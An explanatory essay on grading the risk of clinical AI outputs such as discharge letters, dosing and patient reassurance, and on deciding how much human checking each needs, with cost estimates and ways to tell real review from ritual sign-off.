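Suppose an AI scribe leaves a blood thinner off a discharge letter. The team might score this error 9 for severity because the patient could have a stroke, 8 for detection because a missing drug is easy to overlook, and 3 for occurrence. Multiplying the scores gives 216 out of a possible 1,000. Scoring detection separately is useful for AI text because a dangerous sentence can read as well as a correct one.

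Multiplying the scores is harder to defend. If a tenfold insulin overdose scores 10, 2 and 3, and a wrong clinic phone number scores 3, 5 and 4, both total 60. The team would treat a possible death and a wasted phone call as equally urgent. The scores are ranks, so a 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, by comparison, counts a severe error 24 times as much as a mild one.

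The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed a version for hospitals that scores only severity and probability, each from 1 to 4. The team then asks whether an effective control already exists and whether the hazard is obvious. The method still multiplies two ranks, but it requires the team to identify what would catch the failure.

### The regulators' matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a method in 2014 for sorting medical software into categories, of which Category IV is the highest. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's information is for, and assigning it involves no multiplication.

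| Patient's condition | To treat or diagnose | To drive care, such as by guiding the next test | To inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software that diagnoses a stroke from a brain scan so that treatment can start is in category IV, while software that lists treatment options for hay fever is in category I. The categories don't take into account how often errors occur, so a vendor can't move a product into a lower category by showing that it seldom makes mistakes.

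The matrix sorts whole products, which is too coarse for deciding which outputs to check. A single messaging tool may both confirm appointments and advise patients with chest pain. The matrix also treats information as safer when a clinician decides what to do with it, but this is true only if the clinician notices when the information is wrong.

### Proposals for clinical AI

More recent proposals sort the tasks a clinical AI performs. In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) sort tasks into three tiers based on the harm an error could do, whether staff could reverse the decision, and how much clinical judgement the task needs. Discharge summaries are in the lowest tier and case summaries for ward rounds are in the middle. Drug dosing is in the highest tier, which they would restrict to supervised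 research and pilots. The six authors agreed on the tiers through discussion and call the result hypothesis-generating.

Their lowest tier covers outputs whose errors clinicians can easily detect and reverse, and discharge summaries may not belong there. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes 19 AI errors at a Japanese hospital. Twelve presented old information as current, such as how much help a patient had needed at an earlier assessment. Six were fabrications, including illnesses the patient did not have, and the researchers rated five of these as major. An outdated assessment is especially hard to spot because it is a real finding about the right patient.

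*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI outputs by traffic-light colour. Chart summaries for a clinician to review are green. Draft patient messages and medication summaries are yellow, which requires human review, local testing and a way to report errors. Autonomous prescribing is red unless formal evidence and governance support it. Separating medication summaries from other chart summaries is sensible, but a useful chart summary will usually mention the patient's drugs, so the green and yellow categories overlap.

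Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, let a task move between tiers. For example, a check for drug interactions normally needs a physician's review, but the requirements become stricter if the patient is unstable or data are missing. They also ask whether an error might mainly harm one group of patients. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't detect that pattern, so the hospital has to look for it across many cases. Their framework is a reasoned proposal that nobody has yet tested.

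*MedVAL (2025)* sorts the finished text instead of the task. An AI validator compares the text with its source and assigns one of four levels:

1. Safe to use without additional review.
2. Safe, with optional human review.
3. A person must review it before use.
4. Discard it, regenerate it or send it to an expert.

This directs clinicians to the drafts most likely to be faulty. But if the validator misses an omission, it may assign level 1, and then nobody reads the draft. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies of AI judges. None had tested whether the judges grade severity correctly, and 27 used only judges from OpenAI's GPT family. If a GPT model also wrote the text, such a judge may have the same knowledge gaps. A hospital could therefore use an AI judge's score to add a check, but shouldn't use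 it to exempt an insulin dose from one.

### What a check is worth

The value of a check is the harm it prevents minus what it costs:

*value* = *e* × *c* × *H* − *K*

As before, *e* is the error rate and *c* is the catch rate. *H* is the average harm from an error that gets past the check, and *K* is the cost of checking one output. *H* is smaller if someone else is likely to catch the error later. *H* and *K* must be in the same unit, such as money. When a hospital adds a second check, *c* should include only the extra errors that check catches.

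*Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals’ Guidelines* uses similar reasoning for intravenous drugs in British hospitals. Its model combines the chance that a second nurse does the check with the chance that the check finds the error, then allows for undetected errors that do no harm. Few data exist on how medication errors affect patients, so *H* is usually the least certain part of the calculation.

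In the 2026 nurse trial, independent double-checking raised the share of errors caught by 11.4 percentage points and added 4.96 minutes per set of drugs. If one set in 100 contains an error, double-checking 100 sets takes 496 extra minutes and catches 0.114 more errors on average, or about 73 hours for each extra error caught. If one set in ten contains an error, each extra error caught takes about seven hours.

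Those figures depend on several choices. The trial compared time per set of drugs, not per nurse, so if both nurses were busy for the extra five minutes, the 73 hours becomes about 145 nurse-hours. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, independent checks caught 11% more errors, or roughly seven percentage points, which would raise the 73 hours to about 113. For experienced nurses, who gained 19 percentage points, the figure would be about 43 hours if their checks took the same time. The trial found no gain for early-career nurses, so no number of hours would be enough for them.

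Real error rates vary just as much. *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of about 5.6% for oral drugs and 35% for intravenous drugs. If each set were a single dose, catching one extra error would take about 13 hours for oral drugs and two hours for intravenous drugs. But the protocol also cites an estimate that 72% of medication errors in England do no harm. If that share applied here, catching one potentially harmful error would take about 46 hours for oral drugs and seven hours for intravenous drugs.

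At £30 an hour, 73 hours of checking costs about £2,200, and whether that is too much depends on the error it prevents. Most hospitals would pay that to prevent an insulin overdose that puts someone in intensive care, but none should pay it to prevent a late vitamin tablet. The total also matters, because double-checking costs the English health service £412 million to £1.28 billion a year, according to ISRCTN's *Safe administration of medicines intervention* (2026).

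The error rate *e* of an AI output may be too uncertain to justify dropping a check. If a dosing tool makes no serious error in 1,000 test cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. For a drug that can kill, the hospital should use that upper limit in the formula instead of zero. Recalculation by software costs so little that it is worthwhile even at very low error rates, provided it raises few false alarms.

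### Twelve outputs sorted

This section sorts AI outputs first by the harm an error could plausibly do, then by whether someone would catch the error in time and whether a separate source exists to check the output against. The sorting is inferred from the evidence in these cases. No regulator has adopted it, and no trial has tested it.

Informed human review here means that someone checks the output with the source material, enough time and a list of likely errors. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* similarly argues that oversight depends on what reviewers are equipped to know and do, and that a formal approval step is not enough.

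| AI output | Level of check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New insulin dose | Independent check before action | An overdose can kill within hours. The prescriber chooses a dose from recent glucose results first, and software checks the units and limits. |
| New allergy entry, or "no known allergies" | Independent check before action | The next prescriber will rely on it. A nurse asks the patient an open question, then compares the answer with the entry. |
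| "No follow-up needed" after a test | Independent check before action | Nobody may look at the result again. The clinician reads it and decides before seeing the draft. |
| "You can treat this at home", for a new symptom | Independent check before action | The patient may delay urgent care. The clinician judges urgency from the patient's own message. |
| Renewal of a blood thinner | Independent check before action | A bleed or stroke can come before the next visit. The reviewer starts from blood results and the medical record. |
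| Suggested tests for a stable, long-standing problem | Informed human review | The doctor must order each test and can add a missing one at the next visit. |
| Visit summary | Informed human review | Most sentences are harmless. The clinician compares drugs, diagnoses and findings with their sources. |
| Diagnosis code from a hospital letter | Informed human review | A false diagnosis can mislead later doctors, but the letter usually settles the matter quickly. |
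| Renewal of a plain moisturiser | Sampling audit | Errors are usually mild and reversible. |
| Billing code | Sampling audit | An error costs money and staff can correct it later. |
| Appointment reminder | No routine check by a person | Software can compare the time with the booking system. |
| Thanks, sympathy and headings | No routine check | Nobody makes a clinical decision from them. |

A document can contain sentences from several groups. If a visit summary includes a new allergy and a changed insulin dose, those two entries need an independent check, while the clinician can review the rest as usual. Classifying the whole summary as low-risk would exempt the entries where an error could do the most harm.

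Allergies are in the top group partly because people overlook them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, only 55% of participants noticed that the simulated patient had a documented allergy, even though they had the information and knew they were in an exercise. Asking the patient about allergies takes seconds and doesn't depend on what the scribe captured, although some patients can't answer or don't remember.

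The same output may need a stricter check for one patient than for another. Waiting until the next visit to check a suggested list of tests is less safe if the patient is getting worse, and a moisturiser renewal may need a closer look if the skin has become infected. Software could raise the level of checking using simple rules about age, pregnancy or kidney function, but clinicians must also be able to raise it themselves.

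The highest-harm group has to stay small, but it could easily grow the way high-alert drug lists do. If each check takes three minutes, a clinic with 1,000 AI outputs a day would spend 90 minutes a day on independent checks if 3% of outputs needed one, and 15 hours if 30% did.

### Why reassurance can be dangerous

In the consultations that Wu and colleagues studied, doing nothing was more dangerous than following the worst AI system's advice. An output such as "no follow-up needed" can therefore be dangerous, although it looks less risky than one that proposes an action, such as giving a drug. Safety rules tend to focus on outputs that propose actions.

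False alarms are also more likely to be corrected than false reassurance. A patient wrongly told to come in will see someone who can find the mistake, while one wrongly told to stay at home may see nobody until they get worse. Abdelqader and colleagues include reassuring patients, along with diagnosing and prescribing, among the things generative AI should not do without meaningful clinical oversight.

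A harmful error can be a single wrong number. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* gives the example of an AI that recommends a six-month review for a glaucoma patient who doesn't reliably follow treatment and should return in three months. The recommendation doesn't look wrong, because six months would be reasonable for many people with glaucoma. But the disease damages the optic nerve, and this patient could permanently lose sight.

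Suppose 1,000 patients write about new symptoms and 20 of them need care the same day. An AI flags 18 of the 20, reassures the other two, and raises 50 false alarms. If clinicians review only the 68 flagged cases, they will correct the false alarms but miss the two patients in danger, who are among the 932 the AI reassured. Reading all 932 reassuring drafts at 30 seconds each would take nearly eight hours, and if clinicians catch only a third of the errors, they will probably still miss at least one of the two patients.

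One objection to checking all reassurance is that most of it is correct, so the checks would defeat the purpose of having the AI. A clinic can limit checks at first to patients at higher risk, such as a child with diabetes who is vomiting. Reassurance about a cold that is already improving doesn't need the same check.

The clinic can also make the reassurance itself safer. A parent told only "This is probably a stomach bug" has no reason to reconsider, but may catch the error if the reply also lists the warning signs and says when to call an ambulance. This reduces *H* in the formula without taking more of clinicians' time, but only if the list includes the right signs and the parent can recognise them.

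### Telling a working check from a ritual

A check can become a ritual even when everyone means well. Fylan and colleagues explain that double-checking is demanding but repetitive, so people start to do it automatically. Westbrook adds that many hospitals now require it for more drugs, which makes it more of a ritual. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, warns that improvements in AI can have the same effect on checks of its outputs.

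The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Twenty planted errors can be enough to reveal a large problem. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has about a 96% chance of finding at least 16 of the 20, while one who catches half has less than a 1% chance. The planted errors should include omissions and false reassurance as well as misspelt drug names.

Hospitals can also use records they already have, but these are harder to interpret.

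| Measure | Possible sign of a ritual | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the output open | Too short to read it | The clinician read it in another window |
| Edits | Almost none for months | The drafts have improved |
| Rejections | None in hundreds of outputs | Very few outputs were wrong |
| Disagreements between independent answers | None in 1,000 checks | The task is almost impossible to get wrong |

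The length of time a clinician keeps a note open can rule out a check but can't confirm one. At a reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 300-word note takes 75 seconds to read. A clinician who opens and signs it in five seconds has not read it all, but one who leaves it open for three minutes may have been on the phone instead of reading.

When a clinician edits or rejects an AI draft, someone still needs to check which of them was right. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which AI and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the two disagreed, the human was wrong nearly half the time. A hospital that rewarded clinicians for rejecting more drafts could therefore end up with worse records.

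The rate of disagreement helps show whether checks are independent. If two people each get 1 calculation in 100 wrong, and their errors are unrelated, they should disagree about 20 times in 1,000 calculations. A log with no disagreements would suggest that the second person is copying the first answer or that nobody is recording corrections.

#### Planting errors in live care

The earlier studies of nurses, draft messages and radiotherapy plans used errors planted in simulations, invented messages and mock charts. Airports measure screeners' performance during ordinary work, using X-ray machines that insert images of weapons into scans of real bags and then display a notice that the image was a test. These tests also make targets less rare, which may help screeners stay alert.

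Planting errors in a clinic is risky because one could reach a patient. The London summariser noticed a false diagnosis and still saved it by accident. Software could block a planted message from being sent, but that safeguard might fail too. Using fictional patients in the ordinary inbox would be safer, as long as no pharmacy or laboratory could act on their records.

Staff may also object to being tricked, especially if managers use the results to punish them. They might then concentrate on spotting the tests, perhaps by looking for unfamiliar patient names. Telling staff that tests will occur, without saying when, would be more honest, and reporting results by team would make it easier to treat a low score as a fault in the process. For similar reasons, Pan and colleagues recommend a non-punitive system for classifying AI errors.

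The time required is a weaker objection. Reviewing twenty planted messages at 30 seconds each takes ten minutes. If the reviewers catch only four, the hospital learns that its daily review provides little protection against those errors. It can then have clinicians answer before they see the draft, give them a better source to check against, or stop using the AI for that kind of message.
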